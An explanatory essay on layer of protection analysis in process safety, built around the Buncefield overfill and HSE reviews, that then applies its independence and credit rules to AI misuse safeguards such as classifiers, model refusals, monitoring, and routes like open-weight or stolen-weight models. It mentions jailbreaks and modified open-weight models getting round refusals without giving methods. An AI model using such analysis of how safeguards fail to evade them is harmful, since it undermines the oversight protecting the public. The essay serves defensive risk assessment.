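# Layer of protection analysis and the independence criterion for AI safeguards

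## How layer of protection analysis works

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is a method for estimating how often a particular industrial accident will happen, given the safeguards against it. Engineers in the chemical and oil industries use it to decide whether a plant needs more protection. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers describes it as a simplified quantitative tool built on conservative rules and order-of-magnitude estimates. The calculation is a short multiplication, and most of the method consists of rules about what may be included in it. The strictest rule is that a safeguard counts only if it is effective, independent and auditable. Developers of AI models also use several layers of safeguards to prevent misuse, which raises the same question of how much each layer may count for.

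### A tank that can overflow

For example, a storage tank might receive petrol from a pipeline. A gauge measures the level, a control room screen displays it, and an operator watches the screen and stops the transfer when the tank is full enough. Engineers call this the basic process control system, meaning the equipment and people that run the plant day to day. The tank also has safeguards. If the level climbs too high, an alarm sounds and the operator responds. A trip, an automatic shutdown with its own sensor, closes the inlet valve if nobody has. A bund, the wall around the tank, holds any spill.

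A tank at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, had all of these on the night of 10 December 2005. *Buncefield*, the official account by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates Britain's major-hazard sites, gives the sequence of events. At 3.05 in the morning the gauge stuck while petrol kept flowing in. All three level alarms took their readings from that gauge, so none sounded, and the control-room staff routinely relied on the alarms. The trip should then have closed the valves, but its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The installers had mistaken the padlock for an anti-tamper device and left it off, so the trip did nothing. By 5.37 petrol was spilling from the vents in the roof. More than 250,000 litres had escaped when the vapour cloud exploded, just after 6.00. The blast injured over 40 people and killed nobody, largely because it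 was early on a Sunday and the industrial estate next door was quiet. The fire burned for five days, and the bunds leaked fuel and firefighting liquid into the ground.

Someone counting safeguards the day before the accident would have found five: three alarms, a trip and a bund. LOPA is meant to replace this kind of count. Three alarms that rely on one gauge count as one safeguard at most, and as none if the gauge itself fails.

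### Where the method came from

Several chemical companies developed versions of LOPA in the 1990s. *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026), written in part by two of the originators, explains why. Early standards for automatic trips would have required a minimum reliability for any given consequence, with little regard for the other protection a plant already had. Some companies needed a way to show that a plant was adequately protected without another trip. They discussed their methods at a CCPS conference in October 1997 and agreed that there should be a book on the method. In late 1999, LOPA entered the draft of IEC 61511, the international standard for trips and other instrumented safety systems in the process industries. CCPS published the book in 2001, with Bridges and Dowell as its principal authors. Bridges and colleagues guess that engineers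 have since carried out several million LOPAs.

LOPA spread in Britain after the Buncefield explosion. UKOPA (2008), the association of the country's onshore pipeline operators, records that the task group set up after the explosion proposed LOPA as the common method for deciding how reliable overfill protection had to be, with assessments due by June 2007. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety, sent 15 of the early studies to its own laboratory, where Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, found that most needed significant improvement. In response, HSE included a forty-page appendix on overflowing tanks in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), which sets out the procedure in more detail than most public sources.

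### The procedure

An analysis begins with a scenario, which pairs one cause with one consequence. In the tank example, the cause is a stuck gauge and the consequence is an explosion that kills someone. Groundwater pollution from the same overflow would be a separate scenario with its own target and layers, because a bund may hold back polluted liquid but has no effect on an explosion. Later steps don't correct a mistake in the scenario. Before Buncefield, most analysts would have expected spilled petrol to burn as a pool inside the bund, which is serious but survivable for people at a distance. Bridges and colleagues concede that a LOPA based on that assumption would have understated the risk, and that the layers engineers now think necessary would have seemed excessive.

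The next step is to set the tolerable frequency, which is compared with the final result. HSE bases it on the number of deaths. It treats a single scenario that could kill one person as broadly acceptable below 0.00001 a year, or once in 100,000 years. The threshold is ten times lower for two to ten deaths and a hundred times lower for 11 to 50. Above those thresholds, up to 0.0001 a year, the operator must show that it has cut the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

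The analyst then estimates how often the cause occurs. For equipment, this is a failure rate. For human error, it is the number of times a year that someone does the task, multiplied by the chance of getting it wrong. For example, an operator who sets up 100 transfers a year and misroutes one in a thousand causes 0.1 misroutings a year. For a control system that does not meet the instrumented-safety standard, HSE does not allow the analyst to claim fewer than 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour (roughly 0.1 a year), even if the rate in the site's own records is lower.

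After that the analyst lists the safeguards that qualify as independent protection layers and gives each a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails when called on. A layer with a PFD of 0.01 fails once in a hundred demands. Its credit, also called its risk reduction factor, is 1 divided by the PFD, here 100. A safeguard that does not qualify gets a credit of 1, which leaves the frequency unchanged. The frequency of the consequence is then

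consequence frequency = initiating frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ

Only the initiating event is expressed as a frequency. Every later factor is a probability, which has no units. Multiplying two frequencies gives a result in "per year squared", an error that Bridges and colleagues still see.

The functional-safety standards sort instrumented layers such as trips into bands of PFD called safety integrity levels (SILs). These are the bands for low-demand operation, in which the layer mostly sits idle and only occasionally has to act:

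| Level | PFD | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 down to 0.01 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 down to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 down to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 down to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The low-demand condition follows from how a PFD is calculated. Suppose that a trip breaks silently λ times a year on average and that engineers run a proof test, a periodic check that it still works, every T years. A break happens at a random moment between two tests, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval. The trip is therefore out of action for about λT/2 of the time, and this fraction is its PFD. With λ at 0.02 a year and a yearly test, the PFD is about 0.01.

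Suppose that trip is needed ten times a year. The ordinary formula gives 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 accidents a year, which is too high because the trip breaks only 0.02 times a year and the first demand after each break reveals the fault. When demands arrive more than twice as often as tests, Bridges and colleagues therefore drop the original cause and use the layer's own failure rate, here 0.02 a year, as the initiating frequency.

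For the tank, the numbers might run as follows. The gauge sticks 0.1 times a year. A separate level sensor sounds an alarm and the operator stops the transfer. HSE caps the credit for an alarm that runs through the ordinary control system at 10, so this layer gets a PFD of 0.1. A trip with its own sensor and its own valve gets 0.01, the best that SIL 1 allows. The bund gets a credit of 1, since it does nothing to prevent a vapour cloud, and so do the fire hoses. The result is

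0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year,

or one fatal explosion in 10,000 years. Against a target of 0.00001 a gap of ten remains.

One more layer with a PFD of 0.1 would close the gap exactly, since 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.00001. This layer could be gas detectors around the tank that automatically shut another valve. However, HSE notes that such detectors have a poor record for reliability, and that in still air a large cloud can persist and explode after the overflow has stopped, so the operator would have to show that they act soon enough. A better trip, with a PFD of 0.001 instead of 0.01, would also close the gap. Bridges and colleagues add that analysts tend to neglect another remedy, maintaining the gauge so that it fails less often. A gauge that stuck once a century instead of once a decade would be enough, but HSE's floor stops an operator from claiming that rate for a control system outside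 the standard.

The target covers overflows from all causes combined. Petrol can also overflow because someone sends a delivery to the wrong tank or miscalculates the space left, so HSE has the analyst repeat the calculation for every such cause and compare the sum with the target. If the stuck gauge and misrouted deliveries each contribute 0.00001 a year, the tank is at twice its limit. The method's weakness is that the sum leaves out any cause nobody thought of. None of the 15 studies that Chambers and colleagues reviewed described how its analysts had searched for causes.

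### Conditional modifiers and enabling conditions

The multiplication can also include probabilities that don't describe safeguards, namely those for enabling conditions and conditional modifiers. An enabling condition must hold for the cause to lead to the consequence. A tank can overflow only while someone is filling it, for example, so an analyst might multiply by the fraction of the year spent filling. A conditional modifier describes circumstances after the release. CCPS lists the probability that a hazardous atmosphere forms, that it ignites, that it explodes, that somebody is present and that the person dies. Including these factors gives the full version that HSE uses: for each cause, initiating frequency × enabling probabilities × PFDs × conditional modifiers, summed over all causes.

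Including them can make the estimate more accurate. Not every leak ignites, and CCPS points out that assuming certain ignition may greatly overstate some risks. But Bridges and colleagues would rather analysts left both kinds out, and the worked example shows why. Its result was ten times above the target. Suppose the analyst now reasons that people are near the tank only a tenth of the time and multiplies by 0.1. The result then meets the target, though nobody has installed or tested anything. Bridges and colleagues report that practitioners often add modifiers in this way when the first answer comes out too high.

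Some of the companies that invented LOPA graded consequences by the size and condition of the release, and those grades already accounted for the odds of ignition and death. An analyst who uses these grades and then multiplies by a probability of ignition counts the same reduction in risk twice.

These probabilities must be independent, just as the layers must. Bridges and colleagues give the example of a heated water pipe in Houston. The power to the heating fails once a year, and freezing weather lasts about one week in 52, so the pipe should freeze 0.02 times a year. But freezing weather also causes power failures, and if it causes this one, the estimate goes back to once a year. The probability that people are present has the same problem, because people come to deal with a fault. In one accident they describe, two whole shifts of operators, mechanics, foremen and engineers were standing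 around the fault at the handover, far more people than a typical analysis would have assumed. Bridges and colleagues set the probability of presence at 1 when the cause involves human error or when an alarm sends an operator to look.

HSE is less strict than the method's originators about modifiers, which lower the estimated risk to account for circumstances such as nobody being nearby. British criteria for human safety count deaths, so an analyst has to make some assumption about who is nearby, and assuming that someone always is can be badly wrong for a remote tank. HSE therefore allows modifiers if each is independent, effective and auditable, as a layer must be. The first British studies, however, support the originators' suspicion of modifiers. Chambers and colleagues found the modifiers unjustified and lower than they expected, with the same thin staffing cited both to show that nobody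 would be in the area and to show that nobody would die. Together, the modifiers cut the estimated risk by a factor of between about 15 and about 2,500, leaving aside one study whose recorded figures include an impossible probability of 10. Many of the analysts thus claimed a larger reduction in risk from circumstances than they could have claimed from a good trip system.

### How far to trust the number

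Typical failure rates and PFDs used in a LOPA are uncertain by a factor of ten either way, according to Bridges and colleagues. They would write a PFD of 0.008, drawn from data between 0.1 and 0.001, as 10⁻², give or take one power of ten. They doubt that the errors cancel when these numbers are multiplied, because the same maintenance department, training and management affect every factor. A site that lets its gauges stick probably neglects its trips too. In the worked example, if the gauge, the alarm response and the trip are each three times worse than assumed, the true frequency is 27 times the calculated one, which is more than the gap the added layer was meant to close.

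They support this with a comparison from nuclear power. Licensing studies put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in a million per reactor per year. By their count, the world's reactors had run for around 9,000 reactor-years with five published meltdowns, or roughly one per 1,800 reactor-years. They raise the count to eight by adding three meltdowns in countries without a free press, which readers cannot check. The comparison is crude even without those three, because the count covers commercial reactors everywhere, including Chernobyl, while the United States and many other countries, but not all, required such studies for a licence. Still, the observed rate is several hundred times the estimate, a large enough gap to allow for considerable error in the comparison.

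From this they conclude that a calculated frequency below 0.0001 a year is meaningless, because errors shared across a site's staff will outweigh everything else. That is hard to reconcile with British practice. HSE's targets for scenarios with several deaths are a hundred or a thousand times lower, and the 0.00001 in the worked example is already below the originators' limit. The two positions are compatible only if the target is used to decide how much protection to install and not as a forecast. Bridges and colleagues recommend roughly this approach, using the numbers to compare ways of reducing the risk without trusting the individual values.

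In the British studies, Chambers and colleagues tabulated final frequencies from about 0.00000002 to about 0.002 a year for nominally the same accident, an overfilled tank. Some of that range is real, since the sites handled different liquids from ships, pipelines and railcars. The reviewers do not endorse the data. But site differences alone probably don't explain a factor of 100,000 when so many of the inputs lacked justification.

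### Between a team's judgement and a fault tree

Most plants never needed LOPA for most of their hazards. The usual starting point is a hazard and operability study, in which a team works through the plant section by section, asks what would happen with too much flow, too little or none, and judges from experience whether the safeguards are enough. The originators expected analysts to take perhaps 1 to 5 per cent of the resulting scenarios on to LOPA, those that left the team confused or divided. Some companies now run it on every scenario, but Bridges and colleagues think that effort would be better spent searching for hazards nobody has noticed. The originators think a single trained analyst with access to the plant's experts is usually enough for LOPA, while HSE wants a team that includes people who know how staff actually run the tank, which may differ from what its designers intended.

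Full quantitative methods are at the other end of the range. A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards through every combination of failures that could produce it. An event tree starts from the cause and branches at each safeguard into success and failure. Both can represent a component that two safeguards share, or a layer that only partly works, but they take far longer than LOPA. Bridges and colleagues estimate that LOPA is sufficient in 99 per cent of the cases where someone needs a numerical answer, and takes a tenth of the time. HSE directs analysts to the full quantitative methods when they must add up many outcomes, when the consequences reach well beyond the site, or when a scenario becomes too complex to manage.

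LOPA is fast because it treats the layers as independent, which lets the analyst multiply their failure probabilities. If two layers can fail for the same reason, the product is too small, and the formula doesn't show by how much. Bridges and colleagues say that if the layers are not independent, the analyst cannot use LOPA and must use a fault tree or an event tree.

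## What a safeguard must prove before it is credited

A safeguard gets a credit above 1 only if it passes all three tests in HSE's guidance for fuel-storage sites. It must be effective in preventing the consequence, independent of the initiating event and of every other layer, and auditable, so that people can check that it still works as the analyst assumed.

Published lists of the tests differ. Some split effectiveness in two and require a layer to be specific (designed to stop this particular accident) and dependable (likely to work when needed). An annex to IEC 61511, the standard for trips, applies the tests only to "independent layers of protection", so an analyst can list other protection layers that have not passed them. HSE applies all three tests to every layer, as the 2001 CCPS book did. Bridges and colleagues keep the rule of independence and add four more: the PFD must cover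 everything that can disable the layer, the analyst must be able to defend the figure, the site must maintain the layer well enough to achieve it, and the site's records must show that it does. These additions mostly concern the PFD rather than the device, because analysts often copy a PFD from a table for equipment that nobody has checked.

### Detecting, deciding and acting in time

To be effective, a layer needs a way to detect the danger, work out what to do, and do it in time. HSE treats anything short of this as part of another layer. For example, a second level sensor with its own alarm doesn't qualify by itself, because an alarm can't stop petrol flowing into a tank. The full layer consists of the sensor, the alarm, the operator who hears it, the screen that shows which tank is filling, any radio link to a colleague outside, and the valve or pump that ends the transfer. The layer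 must also work without relying on another layer or on luck, such as the site being empty.

The time limit rules out safeguards that would work too late. At one of the sites whose analyses Chambers and colleagues reviewed, an operator walked round the tanks every two hours, and the analyst assumed that someone had to notice an overflow within 30 minutes. A two-hourly patrol would notice three in four overflows too late, so its PFD is 90/120 = 0.75, a credit of 1.3. The analyst claimed a PFD of 0.019, a credit of about 50, by counting two detectors that the site might install later. The reviewers allowed nothing better than 0.75 until the detectors were in place and in use.

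Noticing the problem may not be enough either. HSE points out that an experienced worker can tell from the smell of petrol that something is wrong without knowing where it is coming from. The worker then has to find the source, identify the right valve and reach it safely, possibly through the vapour. To credit this response, an analyst has to estimate how long all of that takes.

Procedures and training don't qualify as safeguards in their own right. A written procedure can't detect a hazard or close a valve, so HSE includes it in the PFD of any layer that depends on people following it. One of the British analysts multiplied by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for the fire alarm and emergency procedures, which together cut the estimated likelihood of the accident by a factor of ten. Chambers and colleagues recommended removing both factors.

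Evacuation is harder to classify. A gas detector, a siren and a practised escape route might reliably save one particular worker, and could then count as a layer in a calculation of that worker's risk. Across the whole site, the same arrangements will probably save some people and not others. LOPA has no way to represent a layer that partly succeeds, so HSE has the analyst reduce the estimated number of deaths instead of crediting evacuation as a layer.

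### Everything that can disable it

A layer's PFD covers everything that has to work, including items that don't appear on the engineering drawings. Bridges and colleagues call this the boundary of the layer, and they find it the hardest rule for new analysts to learn.

A pressure relief valve opens by itself when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. Plants often fit isolating valves before or after it so that staff can take it out for maintenance. If someone leaves an isolating valve closed, the pressure has no way out, even if the relief valve works. Several companies shared data with a CCPS committee that was writing a 2015 book on initiating events and protection layers. Their relief valves had a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.001 to 0.02, but the isolating valves were closed by mistake 1 to 4 per cent of the time, even though tags marked them as sealed open.

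The protection fails if either valve is in the wrong state, and when the two probabilities are small, they can be added. The best case is 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011, and the worst is 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06. In the best case the isolating valve causes about nine failures in ten, so a better relief valve would make almost no difference. The committee decided that an analyst must use 0.1 for any relief valve with ordinary isolating valves. A site can claim more if independent audits show that its staff leave the isolating valve closed less than 0.5 per cent of the time. It can also install something more reliable than a tag, such as position switches that prevent start-up unless the path is open, or two relief valves joined so that one is always connected.

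The credit for a relief valve has shrunk as the evidence has improved. An example table in the 2001 book gave a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.001, which is a credit of 1,000. Based on industry data, the 2015 committee judged that 0.01 was more likely, which lowers the credit to 100. Isolating valves lower it further, to 10.

Bridges and colleagues object that when engineers calculate a trip's SIL under the functional-safety standards, they count only the instruments. The calculation leaves out the chance that someone switches the trip off for maintenance and forgets to switch it back on, or miscalibrates several sensors in the same way. Bridges and colleagues think these errors can reduce a SIL 3 trip to SIL 1 once it is installed, which would cut its credit at least tenfold. A calculation limited to instruments would also miss the kind of failure that happened at Buncefield,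 where the trip did nothing because a padlock was missing.

Several of the British analysts defined the equipment they were assessing too narrowly. One entered 0.00037 failures a year for a tank's level gauge, far below HSE's floor of about 0.1 a year for ordinary control systems. Chambers and colleagues thought the underlying failure rate probably described only the radar sensor. Many analysts did not say whether their figures covered the valves and pumps used to stop a transfer. Those who assessed deliveries by sea left out the ship's own pumps and valves, and the radios people would use to ask for a shutdown.

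Widening a layer's boundary matters most when the layer has a lot of credit. A common calculation in these studies gave the alarm hardware a PFD of 0.1 and the operator's response another 0.1. The layer works only if both do, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the time, so its PFD is 0.19 and its credit is just over 5. One analyst quoted a generic figure of 0.011 for a motor-operated valve failing to close. Adding that valve raises the layer's PFD only from 0.19 to about 0.20, but adding it to a trip with a PFD of 0.01 more than doubles the chance of failure.

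### Shared parts and shared people

The simplest version of the independence test allows no sharing. If a proposed layer has a sensor, a controller, an operator or a valve in common with another layer, HSE has the analyst count the two as one layer. The same applies to parts shared with the initiating event, such as the stuck gauge behind the Buncefield alarms. When the scenario begins with a valve that won't close, an alarm doesn't help if the operator's only response is to close that valve.

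Safeguards can share components in ways that are easy to overlook. One site in the British sample had two alarms on a petrol tank. The second had its own float switch and was labelled "independent", but its signal appeared to run through the same controller as the first. The analyst gave the alarms PFDs of 0.079 and 0.025 and multiplied them, for a combined credit of about 500. Chambers and colleagues concluded that the pair failed the test of independence. After replacing this and other doubtful values in the study, they estimated the frequency of the accident at 0.008 a year, about 20 times the analyst's final figure. At that frequency, the tank would need a SIL 3 trip, but they suspected that the analyst had overstated how often overfills begin and asked for at least SIL 2.

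An analyst can also make safeguards look independent by splitting one system into two. Bridges and colleagues describe a trip with two sensors, one controller and two valves, in which either sensor can trigger the trip and either valve can stop the flow. Some organisations count this as two trips, each with one sensor and one valve. Suppose each half has a PFD of 0.01. Multiplying them gives 0.0001, but if the shared controller fails once in 1,000 demands, the PFD of the whole system is at least 0.001. Sensors of the same type can also fail for the same reason, as can the valves, which raises the true figure further.

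Safeguards share people more often than equipment. Bridges and colleagues' rule is that a work group, such as an operating shift or a maintenance team, can count only once in a scenario. Assigning the second task to a different person on the same shift usually doesn't help. Of the 15 British studies, 11 relied on two alarms that each needed an operator to respond, and only four had an automatic trip as the second layer. Chambers and colleagues found that the operators running a transfer were commonly expected to answer its alarms too. At one site the same operator apparently answered both alarms. The analyst had multiplied their failure probabilities, 0.1 and 0.085, for a credit of almost 120. With one of the alarms discounted, the credit falls to 10.

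If an operator's mistake starts the scenario, HSE's conservative approach is to assume that the same person will also respond wrongly to the alarm. An analyst who wants to claim that the operator would notice and correct the mistake needs a human reliability specialist to show how this would happen and whether there would be time.

HSE is sceptical of checks by a second person because workers may be reluctant to check a colleague, or may assume that an experienced colleague got it right. The value of the check also depends on the mistake. Suppose a worker has to open a valve. If the worker forgets, nobody may ask for the check, since the request normally follows the action. If the worker opens the wrong valve and then points it out to the checker, the checker will confirm that it is open. If both read the wrong valve number from the same sheet, they will both go to the wrong valve. The analyst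 has to explain what the checker can see that the first person could not. A check that workers carry out by habit, without a formal procedure, gets no significant credit.

Errors of this kind can also go unnoticed in the initiating frequency. One site received petrol from a ship four times a year. The analyst estimated how often a ship with too much fuel would cause an overfill by multiplying those four deliveries by five probabilities, including 0.01 that the ship carried more than its papers stated, 0.001 that an outside inspector missed it, 0.75 for one operator monitoring the transfer and 0.001 for another watching the gauge at the tank. The result was about 0.000000003 a year, or one overfill in 300 million years. Chambers and colleagues noted that both operators, and the alarm that the analyst credited afterwards, appeared to depend on the same gauge. If the gauge stuck, all three safeguards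 would fail together, and the true frequency could easily be a thousand times higher.

### The cap of ten

Some limits on credit apply however good the evidence is. HSE caps the risk reduction credited to alarms that run through the ordinary control system at a factor of 10. The same cap applies to any other instrumented protection that does not meet IEC 61511, even if it has its own sensor and valve. Chambers and colleagues stress that a detailed calculation showing a lower PFD does not raise the cap.

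The cap exists because of how companies look after the equipment. HSE explains its related floor on control-system failure rates by noting that small changes to an ordinary system's hardware or software may not get the scrutiny that the standard demands. A good record is weak evidence about a system that has recently been altered. The cap does not apply to devices without instruments, such as relief valves, but they must still pass the three tests.

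A system not built to the standard can receive a credit of at most 10, and it does not get that automatically. HSE observes that such a system is unlikely to have a reliability assessment, so someone has to work out how much credit to give it. None of the overfill systems in the 15 British studies had been built and certified to the standard, so no instrumented layer should have received a credit above 10. Several analysts claimed more, and one gave a single layer a PFD of 0.0063, a credit of almost 160.

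A company can try to show that an old trip meets the standard. One of the British analysts did this and arrived at a PFD of 0.03, a credit of 33. Chambers and colleagues were wary, because the standard covers a system's whole history, from the first hazard study to testing and maintenance, and a company is unlikely to have those records for equipment that wasn't designed to the standard. They thought a simple hardwired trip had a better chance of being shown to comply than one containing software, and they accepted the analyst's trip subject to a more detailed assessment and a site check.

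### Numbers borrowed from somewhere else

The most common fault that Chambers and colleagues found was copying values from tables in the standard without enough justification. All 15 studies did this, especially for human error, which varies greatly between sites. Nine of the 15 contain a layer with a PFD of exactly 0.19. Nine sites are unlikely to have measured the same reliability, so the figure probably comes from the same pair of table values or from the same consultants.

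The worst case involved the analyst with the two alarms and the shared controller. The reliability figure for the controller was for a different model, and the figure for a mechanical float switch appeared to be for a radar device. Some of the human-error probabilities came from a worked example in official guidance that used made-up numbers to illustrate the method.

A failure rate from a table can be wrong for a particular plant even when the equipment matches. Bridges and colleagues note that a relief valve in clean gas is far more reliable than the same kind of valve in acid. Some sites wrongly claim to do better than the tables because their own equipment has rarely failed. Such a site may have only 20 years of records, which may cover only some of the components and omit faults that staff fixed before they caused trouble. Even complete records would prove little over that period. If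 a control system fails 0.1 times a year on average, the chance of no failure in 20 years is e⁻², or about one in seven, so quite a few sites with ordinary equipment will have no failures by luck.

A layer can be credited with its PFD only if the site maintains it well enough to achieve that figure. Apart from the standards for trips, engineering codes were not written to achieve a particular PFD. As a result, Bridges and colleagues say, the industry is still working out which maintenance tasks are needed, and how often, to keep a device at a PFD of 0.01. For now, they advise asking experienced operators and maintenance staff, then checking the plant's own test results. If those results are worse than the PFD assumed in the analysis, the analyst has to use the results instead.

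For auditing, HSE expects the people responsible for a layer to know how its performance could degrade, what to check and how often, and how to tell that the checks are being done. A sensor needs inspection and testing, and an operator needs an equivalent, such as rehearsing the response to an alarm while somebody observes and records it. Bridges and colleagues report that most of the companies they deal with accept the need to test equipment but have no programme for testing how people respond to critical alarms. They don't count an untested response as a layer, a rule that would disqualify many of the alarm layers in use.

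They also think that companies are discarding most of the evidence they need. Whenever staff find a layer broken, or an accident gets as far as the last layer or two, the site learns something about its real PFDs and should record a near miss. They would expect 20 to 100 such reports for each actual loss, but estimate that the industry records about 2.

### When layers share a cause of failure

A small example shows why Bridges and colleagues insist on a fault tree or an event tree, and not LOPA, when layers share a cause of failure. Suppose two alarm layers each have a PFD of 0.1, so that LOPA gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for the pair. Now suppose that a fifth of each layer's failures come from a controller they share. The controller fails with probability 0.02, and the separate parts of each layer fail with probability 0.08. Both layers fail if the controller does, or if both sets of separate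 parts do, so the fault tree gives roughly

0.02 + 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.026,

a credit of 38 instead of 100. If the controller accounts for half of the failures, the credit drops to 19. If it accounts for all of them, the second layer adds nothing. The result depends mainly on the shared fraction, which someone has to measure or estimate, whether the layers are alarms or safeguards on an AI model.

HSE's simple version of LOPA requires absolute independence, but a more detailed version accepts "sufficient" independence. The analyst must then examine how each element of the layers can fail, typically with a fault tree and a study of human reliability. In this version, two functions of the ordinary control system can share a controller if they have separate sensors, separate valves and normally separate input and output cards. Operating experience supports treating the controller differently, since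 sensors and valves usually cause most of a control system's failures. Bridges and colleagues want separate processor cards as well.

The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because HSE's detailed version normally includes the analysis that the originators ask for. In practice, HSE's version lets the analyst put the result back into a LOPA. The word "sufficient" is risky because it leaves room for argument. IEC 61511 permits a qualitative assessment of whether shared failures are rare enough, and many of the analysts in the British review failed to show independence of any kind.

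HSE also requires that only trained staff change the control system's software, that operators have written instructions for a screen that freezes during a transfer, and that there be a back-up power supply. The control system can be credited with at most two functions in a scenario, or one if its own failure started the scenario. HSE warns that it is difficult to judge whether two functions on one controller are independent, and some companies have a policy of never crediting more than one. A company that cannot support the detailed analysis needed to credit two must also limit itself to one.

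## Writing an AI misuse scenario as a layer analysis

A layer analysis of AI misuse starts, like one for a tank, with one cause and one consequence. The cause, or initiating event, is a person who sets out to get a model's help with serious harm, such as an attack on a power grid. The consequence is that harm. The safeguards are whatever stands between them. With a hosted model, which users reach only through the servers of its developer or another provider, a request meets the safeguards in this order:

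| Order | Safeguard | What it must do to stop the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Account access | Keep the person from getting an account, or from replacing a banned one |
| 2 | Input classifier, a separate model that inspects requests | Block the request before the main model answers |
| 3 | The model's own refusal | Decline to help |
| 4 | Output classifier, which inspects answers | Block the answer before the person sees it |
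| 5 | Monitoring and bans | Find the person and cut off access while they still need help |
| 6 | Obstacles outside the AI system | Stop the person even with the model's help |

The last row covers the attacker's lack of skills, materials or money, the target's defences, and the police. The other five rows belong to the developer. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary developer with closely matching safeguards. That developer also pays people who report jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer what it should refuse, and retrains its models every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it finds. Neither measure would be a layer in LOPA. Both work like testing and maintenance in a plant, so their effect belongs in the PFDs of the classifiers and of the model's refusal.

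A model's lack of ability isn't a layer either. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case, which are structured arguments that a system is safe for a given use. The first relies on the model being unable to help enough to matter, and the second relies on safeguards to control a model that can help that much. Only the second needs a layer analysis, because a model that adds nothing to what a person could already do doesn't start a scenario.

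The initiating frequency has two parts, the number of people who might try and the number of attempts each makes in a year. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the two but keeps them as separate factors, because AI could draw in new attackers or speed up existing ones. The PFDs must use the same unit as the frequency. If the frequency counts campaigns, meaning all the attempts one actor makes towards one goal, a layer's PFD is the chance that it fails at some point in a campaign, which is higher than the chance that it fails on one request.

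The rule that a layer must act in time applies mainly to monitoring. A ban after three weeks does nothing if the person got what they needed on the first day. Clymer and colleagues accept that their argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests.

### Three types of actor

Safeguards that stop nearly everyone may hardly slow a well-funded team. An analyst therefore needs a separate scenario for each type of actor, with its own frequency and PFDs. Three types are enough for an order-of-magnitude method. A casual user asks, perhaps rewords the request a few times, and gives up. A persistent individual works alone for weeks or months. Clymer and colleagues analyse a similar actor, a "novice" who has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. An organised group has several people, money and specialist skills.

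Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) use a finer, five-level scale in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The scale comes from a RAND report on protecting AI models from theft and runs from hobbyist hackers to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The organised group covers a wide range of that scale, from ransomware gangs to intelligence services, so an analyst with enough data would split the group.

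Some invented numbers show what goes wrong when an analyst uses one average actor. Suppose that casual users start 1,000 campaigns a year and an organised group starts one. The developer's layers together fail against 0.001 of the casual users' campaigns and half of the group's. The outside obstacles fail with probability 0.0001 against casual users and 0.01 against the group. The frequencies of harm are

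casual users: 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.0001 = 0.0001 a year

organised group: 1 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 a year

The group makes one campaign in a thousand and causes 98 per cent of the risk. If the analyst averages over all 1,001 campaigns, the developer's layers get a PFD of 0.0015 and the obstacles 0.00011, which gives 1,001 × 0.0015 × 0.00011, or about 0.00017 a year. This is 30 times too low. The people who get past the developer's layers are also the most likely to get past everything else, so the actor's skill is a common cause of failure. Murray and colleagues note in their methodology paper that a model can include skill as a shared cause behind several steps. Separate scenarios account for skill too, with simpler arithmetic. They also prevent a developer from claiming credit against everyone for safeguards tested on ordinary traffic, which comes mostly from casual users.

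### When the developer's layers are absent

Some routes to the same harm never pass through the developer's servers. LOPA treats each as a separate scenario because its cause and layers are different.

| Route | Initiating event | What can still earn credit |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | A person seeks help through an account | All six safeguards |
| Open-weight model | A person downloads a model and runs it | Outside obstacles |
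| Stolen weights | Someone steals a hosted model's parameters | Security around the parameters; outside obstacles |
| Insider | An employee misuses internal access | Internal controls on staff; outside obstacles |

Anyone can download the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. Account checks, classifiers and bans run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to someone who runs the model on their own computer. Refusal training comes with the weights, but anyone who has the weights can modify the model. In their cyber models, Murray and colleagues assume that a modified open-weight model gives attackers complete access to its dangerous abilities.

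A hosted model is in the same position if its weights are stolen. The initiating frequency is then the number of thefts a year, which has little to do with the number of customers who misuse the model. One theft can also supply many users if the thief shares the copy.

Insiders may not need to steal anything, because the developer may already have a version of the assistant that answers every request. Clymer and colleagues have the developer test such a version to measure what the safeguards achieve. Their case that the safeguards will stay in place rests partly on a judgement that nobody outside the developer is likely to be both motivated and able to remove them, which doesn't cover insiders. None of SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios begins with a stolen model or an insider at an AI developer either, so neither work gives a frequency for these two routes.

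The analyst adds up the frequencies of all the routes, as with the causes of a tank overflow, and compares the total with the target. If the hosted route contributes 0.0001 a year and the stolen-weights route 0.001, improving the classifiers tenfold lowers the total by only 8 per cent.

### What a four-month lag does to the credit

How much the open-weight route contributes depends on how close open models are to hosted ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. On Epoch's index of many benchmarks, the gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025 (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

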